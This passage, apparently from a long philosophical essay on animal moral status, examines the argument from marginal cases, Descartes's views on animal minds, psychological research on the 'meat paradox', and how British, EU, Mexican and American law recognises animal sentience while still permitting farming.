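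The alien example also supports Williams less than it seems to. People can resist conquest or extermination because of what it would do to the victims, and a clever dolphin would have the same complaint. If the aliens farmed us out of loyalty to their own kind, Williams could urge us to fight back, but he would have trouble explaining what they had done wrong. Finally, being human could be sufficient for full moral status without being necessary, so protecting every baby because it is human leaves open what people may do to pigs.

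### The disability objection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* explains why disabled people have appeared in this debate so often. Anyone who says that self-consciousness or practical reason justifies treating humans and animals differently has to account for humans who lack both, so philosophers have used those humans as test cases. Singer's 1974 essay described them in terms that are now insulting.

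The American philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has a severe cognitive disability, argued in papers from 2005 and 2009 that comparing people like Sesha with dogs or pigs wrongs them, whatever conclusion the comparison serves. People have long likened disabled people to animals to excuse neglecting and abusing them. She also thinks that philosophers who make the comparison know very little about the lives they describe, and that they try to establish a person's moral standing by listing abilities. In her view, moral standing depends a good deal on relationships, including the one every person has as some mother's child.

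Defenders of the overlap argument answer that it is meant to raise the status of animals. The argument depends on premise 4, that disabled people have moral status. Defenders can also make the case without mentioning disability, by using the example of a newborn with an incurable heart defect who will die within weeks. She has no mental disability, and she will never become rational, so the appeal to potential doesn't cover her. Or they can argue directly that pain matters wherever it occurs, as Singer does when he says that a being's capacity to suffer is enough to give it a claim.

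These replies deal with the suspicion that the argument is a plan to treat disabled people worse. They are less successful against Kittay's complaint about ignorance. If philosophers have underestimated what people like Sesha understand and feel, some of their examples are wrong. That would not refute premise 2, which needs only some humans whose abilities match those of some animals, as newborns' do. But the risk of such mistakes is a good reason to use newborns as the example. Even a sound argument can do harm when people state it carelessly, particularly if readers remember the comparison and forget premise 4.

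### Why not lower the status of some humans?

On its own, the comparison between humans and animals establishes only step 3, that if certain humans have moral status, then so do the animals that match them. One can just as validly start from the belief that these animals lack moral status and conclude that those humans lack it too.

A few philosophers accept that some humans may have weaker moral protection than others. R. G. Frey, a critic of animal rights whom Regan discusses, accepted that if experiments on animals are permissible, experiments on some humans with a comparable quality of life cannot be ruled out. Lloyd reports that McMahan bases the strong right against being killed on a being's actual mental abilities, and considers the resulting lower status of some severely impaired people an acceptable drawback.

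Almost nobody else will accept that babies lack moral status, because people are much surer that babies matter than that pigs don't. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a newborn has moral status and 80% sure that step 3 is correct. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 21%. If both are true, the matching animals have moral status, so this person must be at least 79% sure that they do. To stay confident that pigs have no status, they would have to become much less sure about the newborn or find a good reason to reject step 3. The main attempts to find such a reason all have serious problems.

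Lowering some humans' status also has much worse consequences than it first seems to. Singer pointed out that if we did this without changing our attitudes to animals, we would be entitled to perform painful experiments on those humans for trivial reasons, and to rear and kill them for food. McMahan's claim that they have a weaker right against being killed is not enough to defend farming and experiments, because these also cause pain. Someone who defends ordinary farming by lowering these humans' status has to believe that a baby's agony, apart from the feelings and interests of everyone else, gives people little reason to stop causing it.

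## Do people who eat animals deny that animals have minds?

To avoid accepting all four claims, people who eat pork could reject claim 1 and doubt that a pig has much of a mind. This is more convenient than denying that babies matter, which few of them would do. Critics of farming and animal experiments have long suspected people of doubting animals' minds for convenience, and they usually cite the French philosopher René Descartes as a historical example. Psychologists have looked for the same tendency in people who eat meat today.

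### Did Descartes think that animals feel nothing?

Descartes (1596–1650) held that animals are machines, like clocks, though God built them far better. *Animals* (Hatfield, 2008) explains why, on this view, a dog feels no pain. Descartes divided the world into matter, which takes up space and cannot think, and minds, which think and take up no space. He counted feeling as a kind of thought, so only something with a mind could feel. He argued that animals have no minds because they never use words or signs to express thoughts, and because their skills are too narrow to come from reason. Bees, for example, build fine honeycombs but fail at most other tasks. In 1640 he wrote to his friend Marin Mersenne that animals make the movements that accompany pain in humans but do not have "pain in the strict sense".

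This was a new position. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas had denied that animals can reason and had taught that people may kill and eat them, but he accepted that they have sensations.

In *A Brute to the Brutes?* (1978), Cottingham objects that commentators have confused several claims. Descartes said that animals are self-moving machines without language, thought or self-consciousness, but this doesn't imply that they feel nothing. He called the human body a machine too. In a letter of 1646 he wrote that a magpie trained with titbits to say "good day" is expressing its hope of eating, and that dogs, horses and monkeys perform tricks out of fear, hope or joy. In 1649 he told the English philosopher Henry More that he denied animals thought but not sensation, insofar as sensation depends on a bodily organ. Cottingham admits that animal feelings have no place in a world of only thinking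 minds and unthinking matter. He concludes that Descartes never clearly separated having a feeling from being aware of having it.

Harrison (1992), in *Descartes on Animals*, thinks the letters prove less than this. Descartes used "fear" for the bodily process that prepares the legs to run as well as for the feeling that goes with it in humans. By "sensation" he could mean just the working of the sense organs, which continues in sleepwalkers. An animal could therefore have fear and sensation in these senses and feel nothing. Hatfield agrees, and points out that Descartes told More his opinion freed people from "the suspicion of crime when they kill or eat animals", which it would hardly do if animals felt pain and merely couldn't reflect on it.

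Descartes probably did deny that animals feel, but he wasn't certain. He admitted to More that nobody could prove that animals have no thoughts, since "the human mind does not reach into their hearts". Harrison calls him cautiously agnostic and mentions his pet dog, Monsieur Grat. Fausto (2018), in *A cadela sem nome de Descartes*, is less forgiving. Any doubt Descartes had about whether dogs could feel did not stop him from studying dogs cut open alive, and she cites letters in which he reported what he had seen, such as intestines that moved almost as regularly as breathing.

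### Did vivisection depend on his theory?

Some of Descartes's followers did use the theory to excuse cruelty. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Port-Royal* (1998) mentions Nicolas Fontaine's account of live animals being cut open at the French abbey of Port-Royal on the basis of the theory. Fausto retells a famous anecdote in which the priest and philosopher Nicolas Malebranche kicked a pregnant dog in the belly. When his visitor cried out in pity, Malebranche coldly asked whether he didn't know that the dog felt nothing. According to *Animal Experiments in Biomedical Research*, the theory reassured many physiologists that their work was not cruel.

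But vivisection is much older than Descartes. The physician Galen practised it in the second century, and the anatomist Andreas Vesalius recommended it for teaching in the sixteenth. Several well-known experimenters of Descartes's century believed their animals suffered badly. In 1664 Robert Hooke, of the Royal Society in London, cut away a dog's ribs and kept it alive by pumping air into its lungs with bellows. *Making the anaesthetised animal into a boundary object* quotes his letter to the chemist Robert Boyle, in which he said he would hardly try this again "because of the torture of the creature", though colleagues persuaded him to repeat it three years later.

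The Danish anatomist Nicolaus Steno wrote in 1661 that he disliked torturing animals for so long, and wished that Descartes's followers could convince him that animals have no souls. He couldn't believe this excuse, but he continued anyway. Boyle also admitted that animals suffered, but argued that God had made other creatures for human use.

The theory that animals feel no pain eased some consciences, but it does not explain vivisection. People who fully believed that a dog was in agony still cut it open, because they thought the knowledge was worth it or that the dog was theirs to use. Meat eaters might likewise eat animals without denying that animals have minds.

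### The dissonance account of the meat paradox

Psychologists call caring about animals while eating them the "meat paradox". The leading explanation uses the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the American psychologist Leon Festinger set out in 1957. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and they try to remove the discomfort. Someone who wants a steak but doesn't want cows to suffer may notice the conflict. She can give up the steak or decide that cows don't suffer much, and changing her opinion of cows is easier.

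Mind denial here means attributing less mind to an animal because one uses or eats it. Evidence for it must therefore show that meat eaters' opinion of cows' minds falls when they have a motive to lower it, not just that their opinion is low.

Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) reported three studies of Australian meat eaters in *Don't Mind Meat?*. In the first, students rated how much each of 32 animals, from gorillas to houseflies, had ten mental capacities such as pain, fear, memory and planning. They also said whether they would eat each animal, how bad they would feel about eating it and how wrong it would be to eat it.

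In a second study, students saw a picture of a cow or a lamb in a field and read that it would move to other paddocks and graze. They then rated whether it had each of 15 mental capacities, from 1 ("definitely does not possess") to 7 ("definitely does possess"). After about five minutes on another task, they read that people would kill and butcher the other animal and send it to supermarkets as meat, and then rated that animal too.

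Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated these two studies with 959 American meat eaters, registering their methods and predictions in advance. The results were close to the originals.

| Result | Bastian and colleagues | Jacobs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between an animal's rated mind and people's willingness to eat it | −.42 | −.45 |
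| Correlation between its rated mind and how wrong it would be to eat it | .80 | .83 |
| Average mind rating of the grazing animal | 4.30 | 4.81 |
| Average mind rating of the animal going to slaughter | 4.08 | 4.66 |

### How much mind do people deny?

The correlation of −.45 means that, across species, people tended to attribute less mind to the animals they were more willing to eat. This could be because people deny the minds of animals they eat, or because they avoid eating animals they already believe have rich minds. Some of the ratings may also be accurate, since people have fewer qualms about eating prawns than gorillas, and prawns probably do have less of a mind.

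Jacobs and colleagues also compared people with one another. If meat eaters need to attribute little mind to animals, those who attribute the least should be the most willing to eat them. The correlation was in that direction but very weak (−.06). The study could easily have understated a real connection, because everyone in the sample ate meat and each person rated only eight of the animals, chosen at random. Still, how much mind a meat eater attributes to animals is almost no help in predicting which of these animals they would eat.

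Possidónio, Graça and colleagues (2019), in *Animal Images Database*, asked 509 Portuguese adults, nearly all of whom ate meat or fish, to rate pictures of 120 animals. They found no link between how edible an animal seemed and its perceived capacity to think or to feel. They suggest that a link was hard to detect because participants rated 70% of the animals as barely edible. Their regressions treat each participant as one case. If their correlations do the same, this result agrees with the −.06 that Jacobs and colleagues found across people, and the two papers conflict less than they seem to. But participants did attribute less thought and feeling to animals that they considered more acceptable to kill.

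The slaughter experiment is better evidence of mind denial because only the description of the animal's fate changed. In the replication, ratings fell by 0.15 points on the seven-point scale, as if each person had lowered about two of the 15 ratings by one point. Jacobs and colleagues report an effect size of *d* = 0.30, which divides the average drop by how much the drop varied between people. Dividing it instead by the spread of the ratings themselves, which was about one point, gives an effect half that size.

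Both averages were also above 4, the middle of the scale, so people who read that a cow was going to slaughter still tended to think it had a mind. They may even have fully agreed that cows feel pain, because the average also includes ratings for pride, wishes and planning. Someone who gave a cow 7 for pain, fear, hunger, taste, sight and hearing, and 3 for everything else, would have an average of 4.6. That person would doubt that cows make plans but have no doubt that they can suffer, which is what matters for claim 1. "Mind denial" is too strong a name for this effect, because people usually rate the animal's mind only slightly lower.

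The experiment's design leaves some doubt about what caused the drop. Everyone rated the grazing animal first, so the later ratings might have fallen because people were tired or guessed what the researchers expected. *Meating of the Minds* (Tan, Bastian and Smillie, 2024) answers part of this worry with a study of 311 Americans that varied the order, in which ratings still fell, from 4.84 to 4.64. A cow grazing with its companions may also bring pleasure and company to mind in a way that a cow in an abattoir does not. To help test this, Jacobs and colleagues suggest that future research compare meat-eaters with vegetarians, who have no meat-eating to excuse and so should not lower their ratings if the dissonance account is correct.

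### Do people deny minds in order to eat?

The third study by Bastian and colleagues came closest to testing whether people lower their ratings of animals' minds to feel better. As Scientific American described it, participants agreed to eat either slices of meat or wedges of apple. Before eating, they all wrote an essay on the life cycle of a butchered animal and then rated the mind of a cow or a sheep. Those expecting meat gave lower ratings, and Bastian and colleagues report that lowering the ratings was associated with feeling less bad. Both groups wrote the essay, so it can't explain the difference. Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat this study, although it matters most for the claim about motive.

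Tan and colleagues looked for the same emotional benefit. Their participants chose a meat dish to cook that week, then read about a cow or pig in a field and one going to slaughter, and later rated how guilty or upset they felt. Lowering the animal's rating was not significantly related to these feelings.

Tan and colleagues also asked who lowers the ratings most. Across two studies, those people were less open to new ideas, less able to manage their emotions or more committed to eating meat. The result for commitment to meat fits the dissonance account, since committed meat eaters have more to lose. On that account, people who feel close to animals should also experience more conflict and therefore deny more, but in the first study neither closeness nor empathy made a significant difference. Commitment to meat made no significant difference in that study either, so the evidence for it comes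 from the second study, of 251 people. The researchers had tested dozens of traits and treated the first study's results as preliminary.

In an earlier experiment, published in 2010, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian gave some people dried beef to eat and others dried nuts. Those who ate the beef then felt less obliged to show moral concern for animals and gave a cow lower moral status. Eating beef reduced how much mind they attributed to the cow only indirectly, by reducing this concern. The beef eaters may have cared less about the cow before they attributed less mind to it, which is almost the reverse of the usual explanation.

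Calling an animal food can be enough to make people think it less able to suffer. In 2011 Boyka Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian described a tree kangaroo from Papua New Guinea to American participants. Those who read that local people ate it thought it less able to suffer, and cared less about it, than those who weren't told this. Whether people had killed the animal made no difference. Probably none of the participants had eaten tree kangaroo, so they had no guilt about that animal to relieve. They may have been defending meat-eating in general, or the word "food" may have led them to think of the animal as a thing.

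People can also accept that an animal has a mind but ignore that fact. When Jared Piazza and Loughnan told people in 2016 that an animal was highly intelligent, people gave more moral standing to tapirs and an invented animal, but not to pigs. Memory may make a pig's mind slightly easier to ignore. *Are we smart enough to remember how smart animals are?* reports an experiment in which people recalled on average 2.8 facts about a dog's mind and 2.4 other facts about the dog, whereas for a pig the averages were almost equal.

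### Eating animals without denying their minds

Many people may not need an excuse for eating meat, because they don't connect it with an animal. A supermarket chicken breast has no head, feathers or feet, and English speakers call the meat of pigs and cows "pork" and "beef". In Norwegian and American experiments from 2016, Jonas Kunst and Sigrid Hohle showed some people a roast pig with its head on and others the same pig without it. Those who saw the head felt more empathy and disgust and were less willing to eat the pig. Replacing "beef" and "pork" on a menu with "cow" and "pig" had a similar effect.

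Aaltola (2019), in *The Meat Paradox, Omnivore's Akrasia, and Animal Ethics*, cites further studies in which pictures of animals beside recipes made meat less appealing. This is a problem for the view that people manage to eat meat mainly by denying that animals have minds. If they could simply deny the animal's mind whenever they remembered it, reminders should have little effect on their appetite.

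Forgetting can be deliberate. Aaltola reports a study in which 27–28% of people avoided information about meat that might trouble them. Someone who avoids a film about pig farms because it might trouble them must suspect that it will show pigs suffering, so wilful ignorance implies some belief that pigs have minds.

When researchers ask people why they eat meat, few answer that animals have no minds. In 2015, Piazza and colleagues sorted meat eaters' justifications and found that 83% to 91% fell into four groups: meat is natural, normal, necessary or nice. These are mostly reasons for eating animals, so people who give them are disputing claim 3, that ordinary farming harms animals without a strong reason, rather than claim 1. However, people who agreed strongly with the four justifications also tended to attribute less mind to animals. The reasons people give are also not always why they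 eat meat. Someone who has eaten ham since childhood may not think about why it is acceptable until a psychologist asks.

Aaltola adds another explanation, weakness of will, which Greek philosophers called *akrasia*. Someone may judge that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong and eat it anyway, just as people fly on holiday despite worrying about the climate. This explains some of the gap between what people tell pollsters and what they buy. It does not apply to the many meat eaters who believe they are doing nothing wrong.

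### Preferring humans when minds are equal

Another possibility is that people believe animals have minds but care less about them because they are not human. Lucius Caviola and colleagues tested this in *Humans First* (2022), which reports six studies with 2,217 participants. Most participants gave priority to humans even when the animals were described as having equal or more advanced mental capacities. Other things being equal, participants also gave more weight to individuals with higher mental capacities, but they thought this mattered more for animals than for humans. The belief that animals have simpler minds therefore explains only part of the preference for humans.

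Children show a much weaker preference for humans over animals. In 2021 Matti Wilks, Caviola and colleagues asked 5- to 9-year-olds and adults whether they would save humans or animals. Many children valued one dog's life as much as one human's, and most would save ten pigs over one person, whereas almost all adults would save one person over a hundred pigs. Wilks and colleagues conclude that people probably learn from their society that humans matter far more. But children also learn to reason about consequences as they grow up, and an adult may think of the person's grieving family, so the comparison doesn't show exactly what changes with age.

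Choosing whom to rescue is different from deciding whom one may harm, so in another paper from 2021 Caviola and colleagues asked when it is acceptable to harm a few individuals to save a greater number. Across ten studies with 4,662 participants, people were more willing to harm a few animals to save more animals than to harm a few humans to save more humans. (The American philosopher Robert Nozick had described such a two-part morality in 1974.)

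Participants were more protective of humans than of animals, partly because they thought animals suffer less and have simpler minds. But the difference remained when the animals in the example could suffer more and had greater cognitive abilities than some of the humans, and when participants felt closer to the animals. Participants were most protective of humans, then dogs, chimpanzees and pigs. This order can't simply reflect beliefs about intelligence, because few people would think chimpanzees are less intelligent than dogs.

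Possidónio and colleagues found similar results in Portugal, where they used seven ratings together to predict how acceptable people thought it was to kill an animal for human use. The standardised weight was 0.81 for edibility and −0.07 for capacity to feel. The strong link with edibility is unsurprising, because edibility and acceptability are such similar questions, but the weak link with capacity to feel is striking. Cuteness was the best predictor of the wish to care for and protect an animal.

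### Which explanation fits best?

Most meat eaters do not deny that farm animals have minds. Many attribute slightly less mind to an animal when they think of it as food, and the replication makes this hard to dismiss as an accident of small student samples. But a difference of 0.15 points can't explain why someone who thinks pigs can suffer eats pork several times a week. Giving animals less moral weight and not thinking about them both explain more of this behavior.

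These two explanations cover different parts of the behaviour. A learned preference for humans explains why people accept a ranking in which an animal may die for a human's benefit, though Caviola's experiments involved saving lives, which is a much better reason for harm than the pleasure of eating meat. This preference explains less well why people buy eggs and meat from farms whose methods they condemn in surveys. Habit, price and not connecting the food with the farm fit that behaviour better. No single experiment has compared all these causes in the same people, so their relative importance is unknown. The causes can also reinforce one another, since caring less about pigs makes it easier not to think about them, or to accept a low estimate of their minds.

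### Why the cause of a belief does not settle whether it is true

The belief that cows cannot suffer could be true even if it came from wishful thinking. Testing it requires evidence from the animals' brains and behaviour, not from the believer's motives. That evidence strongly supports sentience in cows and pigs. It is much less clear for prawns, so a prawn eater's doubts may be reasonable even if they are convenient.

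Vegetarians can also have motives for how they judge animals' minds. In the Portuguese study, people who avoided meat rated animals as more able to think and feel than meat eaters did. Michał Bilewicz and colleagues found that meat eaters attributed fewer complex emotions to pigs than to dogs, while people who did not eat meat made no such distinction. These differences can't show whether meat eaters underestimate pigs or vegetarians overestimate them because doing so supports their choice.

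The same is true of the preference for humans. It may come from upbringing, but so do most people's belief in fair trials and opposition to slavery. In 2019 Caviola, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber found that people who strongly favour humans over animals also tend to score higher on measures of racism, sexism and homophobia. This suggests that the attitudes share some psychological roots, but it doesn't show that they are equally mistaken, as Singer's parallel between speciesism and racism would require.

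Psychology can still weaken an argument that relies on what people find obvious. Kagan, for example, supports his view of moral status partly by appealing to judgements that most people share. If people judge a pig's pain unimportant mainly because they grew up eating pork, they would probably judge it so even if it were important, so their agreement is poor evidence. Anyone defending that judgement then needs a reason that would also persuade someone who had never eaten meat.

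## How can the law call animals sentient and still permit their use?

The law offers a second test of whether farming depends on denying that animals have minds. Psychologists can only infer what meat eaters believe about a pig's mind, but legislatures put their view in writing, alongside rules on what people may do to the pig. If farming did depend on this denial, a government that declared animals sentient would have trouble defending its farms. Several governments have made that declaration since 2009, and all of them still allow ordinary farming.

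### What recognition requires

Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union calls animals "sentient beings". It requires the EU and its member states to "pay full regard" to animals' welfare when they make policy on farming, fishing, transport, research and a few other subjects. The duty falls on governments, so a farmer cannot break it. Policy must also respect national customs on religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage, which gives bullfighting some protection. Even so, the EU's Court of Justice relied partly on Article 13 in 2020 when it allowed the Belgian region of Flanders to require stunning before ritual slaughter.

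Britain lost Article 13 when it left the EU and replaced it with the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The Act covers all vertebrates except humans, as well as octopuses, crabs and their relatives. It created an Animal Sentience Committee, which can report on whether ministers have had "all due regard" to the harm a policy might do to animals. The minister must reply to Parliament within three months, but can reply that the government considered the animals and went ahead anyway. The Act creates no offence of cruelty and doesn't change how farmers may treat their animals.

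Mexico's new law also binds the people who keep animals. A constitutional reform published in the official gazette, the Diario Oficial de la Federación (2024), gave Congress 180 days to pass a national law on animal welfare, but Congress took almost two years. The lower house approved the law on 18 November 2026 with 470 votes and sent it to the executive for publication (Izquierdo, 2026, *Diputados aprueban Ley de Bienestar Animal por unanimidad*). According to Cuarto Poder's *Nuevas reglas sobre Ley de Bienestar Animal*, the law penalises dog fights, abandonment and cosmetic mutilation, with fines that can exceed 100,000 pesos. Species Unite's *Mexico passes a national law recognizing animals as sentient* adds that it covers the transport and slaughter of farm animals, but leaves bullfighting legal and lets each state regulate it.

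Cuarto Poder's *Ley para la protección de los animales* quotes the Senate bill's definition of a sentient being as a multicellular organism with a specialised nervous system that allows it to react to stimuli and "therefore" to experience pain and suffering. This skips the difficult step from detecting damage to feeling pain, and read literally, it would cover a housefly. The bill can define sentience this broadly because the definition has so few legal consequences. The bioethics specialist Aída del Carmen San Vicente Parada told Aristegui Noticias that the law recognises animals as sentient but still allows people to trade them, which leaves them at a legal halfway point.

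### How use stays lawful

In nearly every legal system, animals are property. Someone who injures a farmer's cow owes compensation to the farmer, and the cow has no right to sue anyone, including the farmer. Some countries have tried to soften this. Germany's civil code has stated since 1990 that animals are not things, but the same paragraph says the rules for things apply to them unless another law provides otherwise, so a German can still buy a pig, use it as collateral and sell it for slaughter.

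Cruelty laws limit what owners may do to animals, but they usually forbid only "unnecessary" suffering. Under Britain's Animal Welfare Act 2006, a court considers whether the person could have avoided or reduced the suffering, whether they had a legitimate purpose and whether the suffering was proportionate to it. Producing food is a legitimate purpose, so the court asks whether the suffering was necessary to produce the food, and seldom whether anyone needed the food. Humane killing is not an offence under the Act, which also exempts anything that happens in the normal course of fishing.

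A ban on "unnecessary" suffering can still restrict how farmers treat animals. In *Ford v Wiley* (1889), English judges considered the case of a farmer who had sawn the horns off adult cattle, which made them easier to keep together and more valuable. The judges held that convenience and profit did not justify so much pain, although other farmers did the same. English farmers may still dehorn cattle, but they must use an anaesthetic.

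Most American states exempt customary or accepted farming practices from their cruelty laws. A practice becomes lawful once enough farms adopt it, so the industry largely sets its own standard. In *New Paper Challenges Cruelty Exemptions for Food-Producing Animals*, Gustin (2026) reports on a lawyer's argument that could allow prosecutors to pursue some of these practices.

Federal law in the United States protects even fewer animals. The Animal Welfare Act sets standards for laboratories, zoos and dealers but excludes animals raised for food, so it covers a pig in a medical experiment but not a pig on a farm. The Humane Methods of Slaughter Act requires slaughterhouses to make cattle, pigs and sheep insensible to pain before killing them, with an exception for ritual slaughter. The Department of Agriculture does not apply it to poultry, which make up well over 90% of the land animals Americans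 slaughter. A federal animal welfare agenda announced in 2026 expands protection for some animals but leaves out almost all of the 10 billion land animals that Americans farm each year, according to *Trump's ‘New Era of Animal Welfare’ Excludes Almost All Farm Animals* (Scott-Reid, 2026).

These legal devices all take it as settled that people may use animals, and regulate only how they do so. Lawmakers can therefore adopt them while accepting that chickens have feelings.

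### One lamb on a farm and another in a laboratory

Under the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986*, a procedure needs a licence if it causes an animal at least as much harm as inserting a needle would, the same threshold used for Britain's laboratory statistics. Anaesthetising the animal first does not remove the need for a licence.

Farmers castrate many male lambs and shorten the tails of both sexes, commonly without giving them pain relief. They usually fit a tight rubber ring that cuts off the blood supply until the tissue dies and drops off. Defra, Britain's environment and farming department, accepts in its consultation paper *Lamb Welfare* (2026) that lambs can be in acute pain for up to four hours afterwards and in chronic pain for more than 40 days.

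A researcher would need a licence to ring a lamb solely to study its pain. The Home Office would weigh the harm to the lamb against the expected benefit before granting one. A farmer needs no licence to ring a lamb, and according to the NFU, the farmers' union for England and Wales, anyone over 18 may do it in the lamb's first week.

The farmer relies on two exemptions. The 1986 Act applies only to scientific and educational purposes, and it excludes "non-experimental agricultural practices" and recognised animal husbandry. The Animal Welfare Act 2006 does apply to farmers, and it makes it an offence to interfere with an animal's sensitive tissues or bones except as medical treatment. But *The Mutilations (Permitted Procedures) (England) Regulations 2007* exempt a long list of procedures from this ban, many of which farmers may carry out on young animals without an anaesthetic.

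| Animal | Procedure | When English rules require no anaesthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Lambs | Castration | by rubber ring up to 7 days old; by other methods under 3 months |
| Lambs | Tail docking | by rubber ring up to 7 days old |
| Calves | Castration | by rubber ring up to 7 days old; by other methods under 2 months |
| Calves | Destroying the horn buds | with a caustic chemical, up to 7 days old |
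| Piglets | Castration, tail docking | under 7 days old |
| Piglets | Clipping or grinding the corner teeth | up to 7 days old |
| Hens | Removing up to a third of the beak | under 10 days old on larger farms |
| Turkeys | Removing the snood, the flap of flesh over the beak | by hand up to 21 days old |

The rules do not follow differences in sentience. Castrating a horse, a dog or even a farmed deer requires an anaesthetic at any age, though nobody thinks a foal feels more than a calf. The Home Office requires researchers who use cats, dogs, horses or monkeys to show that no other species would do, but not those who use pigs.

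Defra explains that the age limit for lambs dates from a time when people thought that younger animals felt less pain. More recent evidence suggests that young lambs are at least as sensitive as older ones but may be less able to show it. The government has given up the earlier belief, but the rule is still in force. In this case, denying part of an animal's mind helped to create the practice but was not needed to continue it.

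A defender of the law can explain part of the contrast. Experiments are often new and their effects uncertain, so it makes sense to review each one in advance, while a single rule can cover a procedure that farmers repeat millions of times. The needle threshold also doesn't limit how much pain an experiment may cause, and the Home Office licenses experiments that hurt far more than a rubber ring. But the predictability that helps justify skipping individual licences doesn't justify skipping the painkiller, since everyone knows in advance that the ring will hurt.

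Farm and laboratory law both treat suffering, rather than death, as the harm that needs a justification. Under the 1986 Act, killing a laboratory animal by an approved method is not a regulated procedure, and under the 2006 Act, humane slaughter is not cruelty. Bentham held roughly the same position in 1789.

### Octopuses and crabs

One British statute recognises some animals as sentient, but another does not cover them. On 26 November 2026, 126 academics and professionals sent ministers an open letter about this. One signatory, the philosopher Walter Veit, reprinted it in full (Veit (2026), in *Breaking News*).

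| British law | Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | Crabs, lobsters and shrimps |
|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 | covered | covered |
| Animal Welfare Act 2006 | not covered | not covered |
| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | covered | not covered |

The letter adds that rules on welfare at the time of killing do apply to crabs and lobsters. A researcher needs a licence to put a needle into an octopus but not into a crab, and someone who torments either at home commits no offence under the main cruelty law. The evidence for sentience differs too little between these animals to explain the different rules. Parliament wrote the older laws mainly for vertebrates and has not changed them since.

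The government's own Animal Sentience Committee had pointed out the inconsistencies in January. The signatories want ministers to bring the other laws into line and set up a procedure for deciding when new evidence warrants a review of an animal's status. Ministers can already add invertebrates to the 2022 Act, but they don't have to review the evidence. That matters most for insects, which companies now farm for food and animal feed.

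### Farm welfare reform at the end of 2026

In 2021, after about 1.4 million people signed a petition called End the Cage Age, the European Commission promised to propose a ban on cages by the end of 2023. It missed the deadline, and the organisers sued. On 25 November 2026, the EU's court in Luxembourg ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty by not publishing a new timetable. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) describes the ruling as a narrower victory than it looks, because the Commission has to keep its timetable up to date only while it still intends to act, and the court did not order it to ban cages.

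The Commission says it does intend to act. Its livestock strategy of July 2026 promises proposals on laying hens and meat chickens by the end of the year and on pigs by the middle of 2027, according to the British Agriculture Bureau's *EU publishes livestock strategy*. The strategy has no legal force, and the Commission's work programme for 2027 does not mention the reforms. Økologisk Nu, a Danish farming news site, reports that rabbits, calves, ducks, geese and quail still have no timetable. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reports that a leaked draft would give egg producers twelve years to stop using cages. Commercial hens seldom live for two years, so at least six more generations could spend their lives in cages.

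Britain is also moving slowly. In early 2026 the government consulted on ending cages for hens, and the British Retail Consortium's briefing *Food* lists options that include a complete ban in 2030, 2034 or 2037. In late October the ban was still a proposal. Egg farmers object that cheaper eggs from caged hens abroad could undercut them (FarmingUK, *British egg farmers face cheaper import threat under proposed cage ban*, 2026). Their objection also bears on welfare, because a ban that moved production overseas would do nothing for the hens.

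Defra proposes to require an anaesthetic and a painkiller when farmers castrate lambs with rubber rings. It would also permit a clip, already in use in Scotland, that crushes the nerves as it closes. In a study Defra commissioned, young lambs castrated with the clip showed no more acute pain than lambs that were not castrated. The consultation drew 8,000 responses, and its official page, *Lamb welfare* (2026), said the government would delay its reply until the autumn because it was dealing with the hens first.

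California's Proposition 12 avoids the problem of imports because its sales ban applies wherever the farm is. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, and pork producers argued that California was unconstitutionally regulating farms across the country. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), and the law took full effect.

Producers then turned to Congress. In 2024 the House Agriculture Committee approved a farm bill, the package that funds American agriculture, with a clause to stop states from imposing such conditions on livestock raised elsewhere. That bill never became law. Supporters revived the idea in 2025 as the Save Our Bacon Act, and the committee put a similar clause in its 2026 farm bill. Such a clause would remove most of Proposition 12's effect on pigs, because so few of the affected sows live in California.

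### Why courts refuse to treat animals as persons

Some lawyers have tried to bypass legislatures by asking judges to recognise particular animals as legal persons, meaning beings that can hold rights. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group, has done this for chimpanzees and elephants using habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful detention.

In 2014 a New York appeals court rejected the Nonhuman Rights Project's case for Tommy, a chimpanzee whose owner kept him in a cage. The court reasoned that rights come with duties, and a chimpanzee cannot bear legal duties. Babies can't either, but the court said that human beings collectively can. This is Cohen's argument that a being's status depends on its kind, and it has the same weakness when a court uses it.

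The best-known case concerned Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. New York's highest court rejected it in 2022 by five votes to two. The majority accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve compassion, but held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of humans. It also worried about the consequences of ruling for Happy, given how many people keep animals as pets, farm them or use them in research, and thought the legislature should decide on such a large change. In 2025 Colorado's supreme court rejected a similar case for five zoo elephants and said their mental sophistication did not affect the answer.

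The judges accepted nearly everything the scientists told them about elephants' minds but still ruled against the elephants. Their caution about the consequences is reasonable for a court, since judges are badly placed to redesign farming. But it is a poor argument about what animals are owed, because a practice can benefit many people and still be unfair.

A few courts elsewhere have ruled that animals can have legal rights. In 2016 an Argentine judge declared a chimpanzee named Cecilia a non-human legal person and ordered her transfer from a zoo to a sanctuary. In 2022 Ecuador's constitutional court held that wild animals can have rights, while accepting that people may still hunt and raise animals for food.

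### A considered balance, or the owner's interest?

Defenders of the present system see no contradiction. In their view, sentience is a reason to weigh an animal's suffering, and a government can do so and still decide that the benefit justifies it. For example, sheep with soiled tails attract flies, whose maggots eat into living flesh, so docking lambs' tails may prevent worse suffering than it causes. Defra considered a complete ban and ruled it out partly for this reason. The minister Angela Eagle confirmed the decision to Parliament in June (Eagle (2026), in *Sheep*).

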